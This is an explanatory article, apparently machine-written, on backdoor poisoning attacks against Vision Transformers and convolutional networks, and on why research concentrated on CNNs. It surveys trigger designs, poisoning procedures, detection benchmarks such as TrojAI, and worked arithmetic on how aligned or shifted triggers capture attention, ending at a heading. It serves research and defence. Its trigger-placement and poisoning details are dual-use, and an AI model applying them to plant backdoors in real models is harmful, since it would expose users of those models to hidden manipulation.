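# Backdoor Poisoning of Vision Transformers and the Research Gap with Convolutional Networks

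## How image backdoors work and how the two kinds of network read an image

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour, which some authors call a Trojan, in an image classifier. When an image carries a pattern that the attacker chose in advance (the trigger), the model assigns it to a class that the attacker also chose (the target class). The model behaves normally on all other images. Attackers usually plant the behaviour by poisoning the training data, which means adding a fairly small number of altered images to it.

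Researchers developed most of these attacks, and most of the defences, on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), long the standard design for image recognition. Much current work uses the newer Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes images very differently. Published experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this difference makes a backdoor easier to plant or harder to find. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers poisoned, trained and measured their models.

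### The BadNets procedure

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the basic attack in *BadNets*. They copied a random share of the training images, stamped a small mark on each copy and gave it the attacker's label. They then added the copies to the training set and retrained the network without changing its architecture.

Their first test used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The mark was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary MNIST images. They tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. In each case, at most 0.09% of marked digits failed to get the attacker's label, and the error on unmarked digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a second test, on US traffic signs, a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note made the network classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed limits.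 Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, write the stamping step as a formula, which in slightly different letters is

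x' = (1 − m)·x + m·t

Here x is the clean image, t is the trigger pattern, and m is a mask the same size as the image. Multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the trigger replaces the original pixels where m is 1 and leaves them unchanged where m is 0. A 16 by 16 pixel trigger on a 224 by 224 pixel image replaces 256 of 50,176 pixels, or about half a percent of the image.

Training then looks for weights that make the following sum small, where f is the network, ℓ is a penalty for giving the listed label a low probability, y is an image's true label and c is the target class:

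Σ ℓ(f(x), y) over the clean images + Σ ℓ(f(x'), c) over the poisoned images

Ordinary training on a poisoned set minimises the total loss over all images, which already includes both sums, so the victim never has to write down the second one. If a share ρ of the images is poisoned, the average loss is (1 − ρ) times the clean average plus ρ times the poisoned average. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives a general objective with an adjustable weight on the poisoned part, and treats BadNets as the case in which the weight equals the ratio of poisoned to clean images. An attacker who only supplies data therefore controls that weight through the number of altered images, while an attacker who runs the training can increase it directly.

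Minimizing one sum interferes surprisingly little with minimizing the other. Gu and colleagues explain this intuitively with a hypothetical design in which one network classifies the image, a second checks for the trigger, and a final layer changes the first network's output when the second detects the trigger. The attacker cannot add a second network to an architecture that the user has specified, but a large network has enough spare capacity to learn both functions in the same weights.

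### Measuring an attack

Researchers describe most experiments with three numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker altered. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class.

If an attacker alters 500 images in a training set of 50,000, divided equally among ten classes, the poisoning rate is 1%. If the test set has 1,000 images per class and the trained model classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 correctly, its clean accuracy is 95%. The experimenter then stamps the trigger on the 9,000 test images that do not belong to the target class. If the model classifies 8,820 of them as the target class, the attack success rate (ASR) is 98%.

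Papers differ on which test images they use to calculate the ASR, and the 9,000 in the example follow one convention. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) also leaves out images that already belong to the target class. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole test distribution. Under that formula, a model with no backdoor would score at least 9.5% in the example if it recognised 950 of the 1,000 genuine target images despite the stamp. With a thousand classes, this effect nearly disappears. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) uses a still narrower test, counting only images from one chosen source class. A difference of a few points between two papers' ASRs may therefore reflect only which images they counted.

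Poisoning rates are also not always directly comparable between experiments. Gu and colleagues add poisoned copies and keep the originals, so copies of 10% of the images make up only 9.1% of the enlarged set. Many later experiments alter images in place, so altering 10% of the images poisons 10% of the set.

### Triggers and labels

The BadNets mark is a patch trigger, which is small, local and usually visible. A blended trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole image. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues mixed a Hello Kitty picture or random noise into photographs of faces by the rule x' = α·t + (1 − α)·x. This is the stamping formula with the mask set to α at every pixel. At α = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 200 becomes 120. Because the ASR grows with α, the attacker can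 keep α low in the training images, where a person might notice the pattern, and raise it when using the backdoor. In the paper's face recognition experiments, 115 poisoned images added to a training set of around 600,000 could be enough for an ASR above 80%.

A warping trigger distorts the image instead of adding a pattern to it. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) lays a coarse grid over the image (4 by 4 points in the experiments), gives each point a small random displacement, interpolates the displacements smoothly to every pixel, and shifts the pixels accordingly. It uses the same distortion field for every image. People are poor at seeing such changes. WaNet's images fooled human testers 38.6% of the time, compared with at most 8.7% for four earlier kinds of trigger. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the ASR was 99.55%.

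Networks trained on warped images with the plain BadNets method tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, and an existing detector caught these networks. The feature a network learns can thus differ from the trigger the attacker designed. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a third group of training images, with randomly altered warps and correct labels, so that only the chosen distortion would predict the target class.

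Papers sometimes classify triggers differently. Doan and colleagues classify WaNet as a "blending-based" attack because it covers the whole image. Abbasi and colleagues separate geometric transformations from blends. They also list semantic triggers, such as a pair of glasses, and triggers that a generator computes separately for each image.

Attackers also choose whether to change the labels. BadNets is a dirty-label attack. It might label a stamped picture of a frog "bird", so that only the stamp predicts the label, but anyone who looks at the picture and its label can see the mistake. In a clean-label attack, the altered images keep their correct labels. The obvious version, which stamps the trigger only on real birds, mostly fails. When Turner and colleagues tried it, only one class passed an ASR of 50%, even at 25% poisoning. In their explanation, the network can predict "bird" from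 the bird itself, so training does little to make it rely on the stamp.

To fix this, they made the birds harder to recognise before stamping them, either by moving the image part of the way towards another class with a generative model or by adding a small perturbation computed to confuse a classifier. Subramanya and colleagues used another clean-label method, the hidden-trigger attack. It slightly adjusts the pixels of a target-class image until the network's internal features for it resemble those of a triggered image from the source class, so the trigger never appears in the training set. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), which reviews this work, clean-label attacks need a higher poisoning rate and still reach a lower ASR.

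### What the attacker controls

Li and colleagues distinguish three situations according to what the victim takes from somebody else.

| What the victim takes from outside | The attacker controls | The defender controls |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The images and labels supplied | The data once received, the training, the model and its inputs |
| Training as a service | The data and the training procedure, but not the architecture | The returned model and its inputs |
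| A pretrained checkpoint | The data, the training and the model | The downloaded weights and the inputs |

Chen and colleagues assume the weakest data-poisoning attacker, one who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set. Gu and colleagues assume a much stronger attacker, a cloud provider that trains the model for a user. The user sends the provider an architecture and a dataset, and accepts the returned model if it is accurate enough on a private validation set. This check cannot expose the attack because the validation images carry no trigger. The provider may change anything else, and in some of the MNIST runs Gu and colleagues had to adjust the step size or batch size to make training converge. According to the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), outsourcing gives the attacker the tightest control of the trigger and the highest ASR.

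The checkpoint case matters because few users train a large network from scratch. Gu and colleagues backdoored a network for US traffic signs, then adapted it to Swedish signs as a user might, keeping the convolutional layers and retraining the rest on clean data. The adapted network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. The accuracy of a network without the backdoor fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor survived in a weaker form, since the trigger still caused errors but no longer led to one particular class.

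A victim can also fine-tune a clean checkpoint on poisoned data. Subramanya and colleagues poisoned 600 images, about 0.05% of ImageNet (the standard set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes), and trained only the last layer of each network. The rest was a frozen backbone, a pretrained network whose weights stay fixed. The poison can only train the last layer to use features the backbone already has, not create a new trigger detector inside it, so the resulting ASR does not measure the same thing as ASR after training the entire network.

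### How a convolutional network reads an image

A CNN slides small filters over the image. Each filter is a grid of weights, often 3 by 3 or 5 by 5, and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. The network applies the same filter at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the image. The next layer applies its own filters to these responses. Between layers, many CNNs use pooling, which shrinks the grid of responses by replacing each small block with its average or maximum.

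Stacking such layers widens the receptive field, the region of the original image that can influence one unit. In the MNIST network of Gu and colleagues, which takes images of 28 by 28 pixels, a unit in the first layer of 5 by 5 filters depends on a region of 5 by 5 pixels. Pooling over 2 by 2 blocks increases this region to 6 by 6 pixels, a second layer of 5 by 5 filters increases it to 14 by 14, and a second pooling increases it to 16 by 16. The resulting map has 4 by 4 positions, and two fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every position, produce the answer.

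If the trigger is the last pixel in the corner, only one filter position in the first layer covers it, and only one of the 16 positions in the last map depends on it. The network doesn't combine information from the trigger and the strokes in the opposite corner until the fully connected layers.

Gu and colleagues looked inside their backdoored networks and found that some first-layer filters in the digit network appeared to detect only the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign network, perhaps because signs and the stickers on them appear at many sizes and angles. However, three groups of units in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. A CNN can evidently build a trigger detector step by step, much as it builds one for a wheel or a face.

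### How a Vision Transformer reads an image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the Transformer, a design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. Its model, ViT, cuts the image into squares and treats them like the words of a sentence. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in 14 rows of 14.

Each square holds 16 · 16 · 3 = 768 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The network multiplies them by a learned matrix (the embedding) to get a vector called a token. In ViT-Base, the smallest model in the paper, a token also has 768 entries. The network then adds a learned position vector to each token, because attention by itself doesn't account for order. These position vectors initially contain no information about rows and columns, so the model has to learn from data which squares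 are neighbours. An extra token, the CLS token, brings the total to 197. It doesn't represent any part of the image but gathers information from the other tokens, and the classifier uses only its final state.

The tokens then pass through a stack of identical layers, 12 in ViT-Base, each with two steps. In the first, self-attention, the network computes three vectors from every token by multiplying it with three learned matrices: a query q, a key k and a value v. The product of token i's query with token j's key is a score for how relevant j is to i. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

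Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the sum in the denominator runs over all 197 tokens. For each token i, the weights Aᵢⱼ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 over all j. The output for token i is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ. The exponential magnifies differences between scores, so a single trigger token can outweigh many ordinary ones.

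Each layer runs several such calculations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. ViT-Base has 12 heads per layer, with queries, keys and values of 64 entries each. Another matrix combines the heads' results into one update per token. In the second step, a small two-layer network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) processes each token separately.

Neither step overwrites a token. Each adds its result to what was there:

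z ← z + attention(z), then z ← z + MLP(z)

The formulas leave out a rescaling before each step. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, call the running total the residual stream, a shared state that every component adds to. Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLPs process each token separately. For a trigger in a corner to affect the prediction, attention heads must carry information about it to the CLS token, either directly or through other tokens.

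A ViT can combine information from distant parts of an image much earlier than a CNN. Any two squares can exchange information in the first layer, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers attend to most of the image, while others attend locally. The position of a patch trigger relative to the grid also matters, which has no close parallel in a CNN. A 16 by 16 trigger that coincides with a square changes one token out of 196. If the trigger is shifted eight pixels both horizontally and vertically, it covers parts of four squares and changes four tokens. A blended or warping trigger changes nearly all of the tokens.

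Because a ViT can connect any part of an image with any other, it needs more training data than a CNN, which has locality and shared filters built in. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that CNNs do better than ViTs after pretraining on ImageNet alone, but that ViTs overtake them after pretraining on 14 to 300 million images. DeiT, a later family of ViTs, reached good results on ImageNet alone with a changed training recipe. Most backdoor experiments on ViTs still start from a pretrained checkpoint. Doan and colleagues do so because large ViTs overfit when trained from scratch on small datasets.

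### Four defensive tasks

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean several things, and a method that does one of them well may be of no use for another.

Filtering training data means finding the poisoned images before or during training. In a simple example, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned. Mislabelled images tend to have a high loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. The method requires access to the training data, which the buyer of a finished model does not have, and clean-label attacks aim to get past the human inspection that follows it.

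Input-level detection tests whether an image carries a trigger, usually while the model is in use. STRIP, a well-known method, perturbs the incoming image repeatedly and checks whether the prediction changes. The prediction changes for a clean image but tends to stay the same for a triggered one, because the trigger keeps forcing the target class. Detectors are usually measured by their true positive rate, the share of triggered images they flag, and their false positive rate, the share of clean images they flag. If ten of 10,000 images carry a trigger, a detector with rates of 95% and 5% flags nine or ten of them, along with about 500 clean images.

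Model-level detection tests whether a trained model contains a backdoor, typically without access to any triggered images. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images to that class. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the others, the model is suspect. Neural Cleanse detected the first, plainly trained WaNet models. It relies on the assumption that a trigger is a small patch, and Nguyen and Tran observe that the other defences they review share this assumption.

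Removal defenses try to repair the model. Fine-Pruning, for example, deletes units that stay dormant on clean images, on the theory that the backdoor uses them. A successful repair lowers the ASR and leaves clean accuracy roughly unchanged. A low ASR alone is weak evidence of success, since a repaired model may stop assigning triggered images to the target class but still misclassify them.

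## What the published record shows about the concentration on convolutional networks

Most of the attacks and defences described so far are older than the ViT. Gu and colleagues released BadNets in August 2017, Fine-Pruning followed in 2018, and Neural Cleanse and STRIP came in 2019. Dosovitskiy and colleagues published the ViT paper in October 2020, so early researchers had no ViTs to attack. Estimates of how slowly the field moved after that depend on the starting date and on whether they count papers or the collections of poisoned models that researchers share for testing detectors.

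### The first studies of Vision Transformers

The first published backdoor attack on ViTs came in November 2021. In *DBIA*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in a trained model without using its original training data. They observed that researchers had studied backdoors extensively in CNNs, but nobody knew whether vision Transformers were vulnerable too. Two more papers followed in June 2022, one by Doan and colleagues and one by Subramanya and colleagues.

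Lv and colleagues say they were the first to investigate backdoor attacks on vision Transformers, and Subramanya and colleagues say they were the first to show that ViTs are vulnerable to them. Subramanya and colleagues cite a "concurrent" attack that starts from a fully trained model, uses substitute data and optimises the trigger to attract the model's attention. That description matches DBIA, which was public seven months earlier, so Lv and colleagues have the better claim to the first attack. Subramanya and colleagues also claim, more narrowly, to have been the first to backdoor a ViT purely by poisoning data while keeping the trigger hidden, and DBIA does not contradict that. Doan and colleagues claim only to have been the first to propose a defence that exploits a property specific to ViTs.

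Publication dates overstate part of the delay. Doan and colleagues say in a footnote that they first submitted their paper to a conference in November 2021, the month DBIA appeared. They then submitted it to a second conference, released it publicly in June 2022, and published it at a third conference in 2023. Dating the work by its conference year would therefore place it two years too late. At least two groups were evidently working on the subject within about a year of the ViT paper.

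The first backdoor study of ViTs appeared 13 months after the ViT paper. For CNNs, the gap was about five years, from a CNN's win in the 2012 ImageNet competition to BadNets. This comparison is a little unfair to the earlier researchers, because Gu and colleagues had to invent a method that their successors could reuse. The first ViT study came 51 months after BadNets, but the ViT paper had not yet been published for the first 38 of those months.

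The gap looks much wider when measured by the number of studies than by how soon the first one appeared. Doan and colleagues cite more than twenty earlier works on backdoor attacks and defences, but they knew of only one, DBIA, that dealt with ViTs.

### Architectures in the shared test sets

Research on model-level detection needs many trained models, some clean and some with backdoors. Because training them is expensive, a public collection can determine which architectures a line of research uses. *TRIGS* (Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed, 2023) reports that most earlier work relied on private collections, usually small ones, and that the vast majority of models in public collections were convolutional. Its examples include two sets of CNNs released in 2020 with a detector called Universal Litmus Patterns. One contains 1,200 VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the other contains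 2,200 small ResNets trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

A larger collection comes from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. In each round, the organisers trained a new set of models, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the competing teams' detectors on models that the teams could not see. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives a total of 19,264 models across all rounds, roughly half of them with backdoors. The rounds covered language, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity as well as images.

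The first round, in June 2020, came four months before the ViT paper. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* lists three CNN architectures: ResNet50, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. NIST wanted to know how architecture, trigger size and the share of poisoned images affected the detectability of backdoors in "CNN AI models". None of the three factors had a strong effect. The architecture result covers only differences among these three CNNs.

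NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* lists 23 variants from eight families for the second round, in August 2020, again all convolutional. NIST's *image classification dec2020* describes the design of the third round, in December 2020, as identical to an earlier round's. The catalogue entry for the fourth round, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, mentions only "a variety of model architectures". It dates from February 2021, four months after the ViT paper, so these models were very probably CNNs too.

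The next image-classification round, NIST's *image-classification-sep2022* from September 2022, includes a ViT. Its architectures are ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Base/32. ViT-Base/32 divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels, while the more common ViT-Base/16 divides it into 196 smaller squares. The error margins that Reese and colleagues report for two teams' results fit an even split of the test set, with 72 models of each architecture. If the rest of the round was also split evenly, the whole round contained about 240 ViTs.

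The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, an open competition, used about three times as many ViTs, though they made up a smaller share of its models. According to the competition's page *Tracks*, the organisers trained convolutional networks on MNIST, Wide Residual Networks (also CNNs) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ViTs on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The detection track had 3,000 networks, with 1,000 each for training, validation and testing. These were split evenly over the four datasets, so 750 were ViTs.

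The competition gave many researchers ViTs to examine, but it could not isolate the effect of the architecture. Every ViT classified traffic signs and no CNN did, so if a detector did worse on the ViTs, the cause might have been the architecture, the traffic signs or both. Another track, in which participants designed backdoors to evade detectors, used only MNIST and therefore only CNNs.

Hussein and colleagues then built a collection of only ViTs. They started from one public ViT-Base/16 checkpoint and trained 1,200 copies for one more pass through 90% of the ImageNet training set. They left half of the copies clean. For each of the others, they chose a random target class, generated a random 32 by 32 pixel trigger and placed it on 1% of the training images. Accuracy on clean images fell from 81% to about 79% in the clean copies and to 78–79% in the backdoored ones.

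The date of this collection is also ambiguous. In the first version of *Trojan Model Detection Using Activation Optimization* (2023), Hussein and colleagues promised to release the models soon. The later version links to the code and data, and the conference version appeared in 2024.

| Collection | Date | Models | Networks | ViTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Litmus Patterns | 2020 | 3,400 | VGG, small ResNet | 0 |
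| TrojAI, first round | June 2020 | 1,200 | 3 CNNs | 0 |
| TrojAI, second round | August 2020 | 1,392 | 23 CNN variants | 0 |
| TrojAI, third round | December 2020 | 1,584 | As in an earlier round | 0 (inferred) |
| TrojAI, fourth round | February 2021 | 1,583 | "A variety" | 0 (inferred) |
| TrojAI, eleventh round | September 2022 | 720 | ResNet50, MobileNetV2, ViT-Base/32 | About 240 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, detection track | 2022 | 3,000 | CNNs, ViTs | 750 |
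| TRIGS | 2023 | 1,200 | ViT-Base/16 | 1,200 |

About 2,190 of the 14,079 models in these collections (16%) are ViTs. The 9,159 models from before 2022 probably include none, while ViTs make up about 45% of the 4,920 models from 2022 onwards. The table leaves out 311 models that the TrojAI organisers built in 2024 to test repair methods, because the catalogue entry for their training set, also titled *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, describes the networks only as "a small set of model architectures".

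The 45% ViT share since 2022 overstates the variety of the recent models. More than half of those ViTs are copies of one checkpoint, each fine-tuned for one extra epoch. Without this collection of 1,200 copies, the share falls to about 27%. Reese and colleagues explain that in TrojAI's early rounds, the organisers trained each model from scratch with a different random seed, which gave the models very different weights. When the organisers later put backdoors into pretrained models, the weights changed very little. The 1,200 copies can test a detector on hundreds of different triggers, but they contain little variation among ViTs.

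Transformers also entered TrojAI through object detection, in which a model draws boxes around the things it recognises. The February 2023 round used two convolutional detectors and DETR, which puts a Transformer on top of a CNN. It had no DETR models for one of its datasets, the aerial photographs of DOTA_v2, and NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* gives unstable training as the reason.

BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks, defences and poisoned models, now includes poisoned ViT-Base/16 models. Researchers can therefore test an existing defence on a ViT without training one first.

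### Counts for 2025 and 2026

The count of models above relies on the TrojAI final report, published in January 2026. Papers are harder to count by architecture because surveys tend to sort them in other ways. For example, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) compares its survey of repair methods with eight earlier surveys. Its table lists each survey's year, domain, defensive tasks and number of methods tested, but not the architectures covered.

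Dunnett and colleagues ran 16 repair methods against eight attacks on three datasets and four architectures, a total of 122,236 experiments. They found that most newer methods did not clearly improve on two early ones. They also criticize researchers for testing many methods on a narrow range of attacks, datasets and architectures. This criticism applies to CNNs as well as ViTs, because a method tested on a single ResNet may also fail on a different CNN.

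In their 2026 report, Reese and colleagues review the wider literature and give three attacks and five defences as examples from computer vision. They do not describe any of the eight as designed for a ViT, although one defence concerns large models that process both images and text. They present the list as a small sample, so it cannot show what share of current papers deal with ViTs, but it does suggest which works came to mind when people at the centre of the field summarised it.

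A search for "Vision Transformer" in titles would miss papers that test a ViT alongside several CNNs and mention it only in a table. It would also count some mixed studies as pure ViT research, such as Doan and colleagues' paper, which has "Vision Transformer" in its title but compares two ViT variants with three CNNs. The choice of venues also affects the result. Dunnett and colleagues included only highly ranked conferences and journals, which excludes a preprint until such a venue accepts it, so Doan and colleagues' work would enter the record more than a year after its first submission.

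Even a perfect count of papers would measure research effort, not how hard the problem is. If 90% of papers used CNNs, their methods might transfer to ViTs unchanged or fail completely, and only experiments could show which. Ten papers that vary the training, the trigger and the model would also provide more evidence than ten that run the same attack on the same checkpoint.

### Why researchers concentrated on convolutional networks

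Timing explains much of the early concentration on CNNs. ViTs did not exist for the first three quarters of the time between BadNets and DBIA. Two of TrojAI's first four image-classification rounds came before the ViT paper, and the other two came within four months after it. The organisers then ran no image-classification round for about a year and a half, and the next one included a ViT. Reese and colleagues describe CNNs as the "mainstay" of computer vision in the programme's early years.

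In that interval the organisers turned mostly to language. Between March 2021 and January 2022 they held five rounds with 6,522 models for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text or answering questions about it. DBIA appeared during the same period. The final report documents this change of subject, but it is only an inference that similar changes elsewhere drew researchers away from ViTs. The timing also cannot explain why studies after 2022 would still leave out ViTs, since pretrained ViTs were easy to obtain by then.

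A more technical explanation is that the images are small. MNIST images measure 28 by 28 pixels, CIFAR images measure 32 by 32, and the Trojan Detection Challenge used traffic signs shrunk to 32 by 32. A standard ViT-Base/16 would cut a 32 by 32 image into only four squares. Enlarging the image to the usual 224 by 224 pixels multiplies the number of pixels by 49 but adds no detail. Using squares of 4 by 4 pixels would give 64 tokens, but each square would hold 48 numbers instead of 768, so the first layer of the pretrained checkpoint would no longer fit. CNN filters, by contrast, can slide over an image of almost any size.

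Small datasets cause a separate problem, overfitting, which led Doan and colleagues to start from pretrained ViTs. They give the same reason for pretraining BiT, a large CNN, so the difficulty comes partly from model size and not only from attention. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge also used ViTs on 32 by 32 images, so small images made ViTs inconvenient but did not rule them out. The published record documents these sizes and the training practice, but the idea that they kept researchers using CNNs is an inference.

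The cost of pretraining at first seems a stronger reason for the focus on convolutional networks. The original ViT performed best after pretraining on JFT-300M, a dataset of 300 million images that Subramanya and colleagues describe as proprietary. Few academic groups could have repeated that pretraining.

An attacker who starts from someone else's checkpoint doesn't have to pretrain the model. Lv and colleagues planted their backdoors in under eight minutes on a single consumer graphics card, and Subramanya and colleagues trained only the final layer, for ten epochs. Once the checkpoints were public, pretraining was no great obstacle to a single attack on a ViT.

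They matter much more to anyone who needs hundreds of independently trained models. Reese and colleagues put the training time for a TrojAI image-classification model at five to ten hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, a round of 1,200 models takes 6,000 to 12,000 processor hours, or 250 to 500 days on one processor. Training as many ViTs from scratch on ImageNet would take far longer, which is probably why Hussein and colleagues trained each of theirs for only one epoch.

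Backdoor experiments on ImageNet require more computation than those on smaller datasets, for CNNs as well as ViTs. The detector in TRIGS generates up to two images for each class that a model recognises, or up to 20 for a CIFAR-10 model and 2,000 for an ImageNet model. Hussein and colleagues trained most versions of their detector ten times on the smaller datasets but only three times on ImageNet, citing the computation required. The extra computation probably did more to shape the ViT experiments than to prevent them, by favouring backdoors added to clean checkpoints over backdoors present from the start of pretraining.

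Researchers also reuse existing test sets and code, as several of them report. Hussein and colleagues chose three detectors for comparison because their code was available and could run on new datasets. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge adapted the BadNets and blended attacks, and offered Neural Cleanse and two other existing detectors as baselines. NIST describes the 2022 TrojAI round as an extension of the fourth round. Subramanya and colleagues took their hidden-trigger attack from earlier work on CNNs, along with its 30-by-30-pixel trigger size and its practice of averaging over ten random pairs of classes.

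This habit gives researchers a reason to keep using old networks. To compare a new detector with published results, they have to run it on the same models, and most of the early public models were CNNs. Replacing the familiar ResNet with a ViT would make that comparison impossible, so testing a ViT means extra work. This incentive plausibly slowed research on ViTs, but none of these studies measured its effect.

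Attacks developed on convolutional networks can be easier to apply to ViTs than defences. BadNets needs only images and labels, so Doan and colleagues and Subramanya and colleagues could apply it to ViTs almost unchanged. A defence that inspects a network's internal parts may need a new design if it expects convolutional filters. For example, the survey by Dunnett and colleagues lists a convolutional layer's filter matrix among its standard symbols, but a ViT's attention layers have no such matrix.

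## A worked calculation of what attention does to a trigger

A convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image, whereas an attention layer computes its weights from the image itself. A trigger can therefore change how much information the network takes from every other part of the image. Simple arithmetic shows how large that change can be and when it does not make the trigger more effective.

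### From the trigger's pixels to tokens

In a ViT with 16 by 16 squares, square j becomes the token

zⱼ = E·xⱼ + pⱼ

where xⱼ holds the square's 768 pixel values, E is the embedding matrix and pⱼ is the position vector. A 16 by 16 trigger that lines up with the grid replaces all 768 values. The token at that position is then the same in every triggered image, whatever the image shows, so the first layer only has to recognise one fixed vector.

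If the attacker shifts the trigger by 8 pixels both horizontally and vertically, each of the four tokens it touches combines 192 numbers from the trigger (a quarter of the total) with 576 from the image. Because the embedding is linear, each token is the sum of a fixed part from the trigger and a part that varies with the image. The network now has to recognise four different fragments against a changing background. Even a shift of one pixel in each direction, which leaves 225 of the trigger's 256 pixels in the same square, means that each of those pixels is multiplied by different weights in E, so the token passed to the next layer may be quite different.

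A trigger placed without regard to the patch grid will rarely line up with it. A 16 by 16 trigger fits into a 224 by 224 image at 209 · 209 = 43,681 positions, and only 196 of them (0.4%) line up with the grid. The trigger overlaps two tokens at 12.5% of positions and four tokens at 87%.

Placement matters less for larger triggers. A 30 by 30 trigger, the size that Subramanya and colleagues used, touches four tokens at 4% of positions, six at 32% and nine at 64%. At 87% of positions it also fills exactly one token completely, which makes that token the same in every image, although which part of the trigger fills it depends on the placement.

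### From scores to attention weights

ViT-Base computes an attention score by dividing the dot product of a query and a key by √d = √64 = 8. Two unrelated vectors with entries of typical size 1 usually score between −2 and 2. If all 64 entries of both vectors equal 1, the dot product is 64 and the score is 8.

Suppose the CLS token is collecting information from the 196 image tokens (leaving out its own key for simplicity). The trigger token scores s and the other 195 score 0. The trigger's attention weight is then

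a = eˢ / (eˢ + 195)

The trigger token's attention weight, a, is about 0.5% at s = 0, 43% at s = 5 and 94% at s = 8. The head's output is a·v_T + (1 − a)·v̄, where v_T is the trigger token's value vector and v̄ is the average value vector of the other tokens. At s = 8, the ordinary content of the image therefore receives only 6% of the weight.

The ordinary scores don't have to be zero, because adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged. But the trigger still has to outscore the other tokens, and high scores elsewhere reduce its weight. If ten tokens on the main object score 5 and the remaining 185 score 0, a trigger token that scores 8 gets 64% of the weight instead of 94%.

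The effect of misalignment depends on the score each fragment of the trigger gets. The table compares one filled token with four quarter-filled ones, assuming either that each fragment gets a quarter of the full score or that the network has learned to give each fragment the full score.

| Full score | One aligned token | Four fragments at a quarter of the score | Four fragments at the full score |
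|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 43% | 7% | 76% |
| 8 | 94% | 13% | 98% |

If the score drops in proportion to the covered area, the exponential sharply reduces the attention weight a misaligned trigger receives. If training has instead produced a good detector for each fragment, the four tokens together receive more weight than one aligned token: 76% instead of 43% at a score of 5, though only 98% instead of 94% at a score of 8. A poisoned model can learn such detectors because it is trained on the same misaligned trigger many times. By this arithmetic, an aligned trigger should be easier to learn, but a misaligned one need not fail. In *You Are Catching My Attention*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues moved a trigger off the grid in poisoned DeiT models and found that ASR fell by only a few points.

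### The contrast with average pooling

Many CNNs, including the ResNets, end with global average pooling. For a 224 by 224 image, ResNet50's last feature map has 7 by 7 locations, and the network averages each feature over all 49. Every location has a weight of 1/49, or about 2%, whatever it contains.

If a trigger raises a feature by h at one location, the average rises by h/49, so raising the average by 1 takes a rise of 49 at that location. If the location had a 43% weight, a rise of about 2.3 would be enough. A trigger in a CNN therefore depends on the size of its activation, while a trigger in a ViT can also increase its own weight.

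A CNN is still vulnerable. Training can produce filters that respond very strongly to the trigger, and the receptive fields in a deep CNN overlap so much that one trigger affects several of the 49 locations. Some CNNs also use maximum pooling between layers, which keeps only the strongest response in each block and so acts as a local version of the softmax.

A ViT can also use average pooling. Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced the CLS token with an average over the image tokens and got similar accuracy after adjusting the learning rate. Each token in such a model has a fixed weight of 1/196 in the final average, which is smaller than 1/49, but the trigger's influence can exceed that weight because the attention layers come before the pooling. If every token gives the trigger 43% of its attention in an earlier layer, every token carries a share of the trigger's value vector, and averaging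 the tokens preserves that share.

### Why a faint trigger works differently

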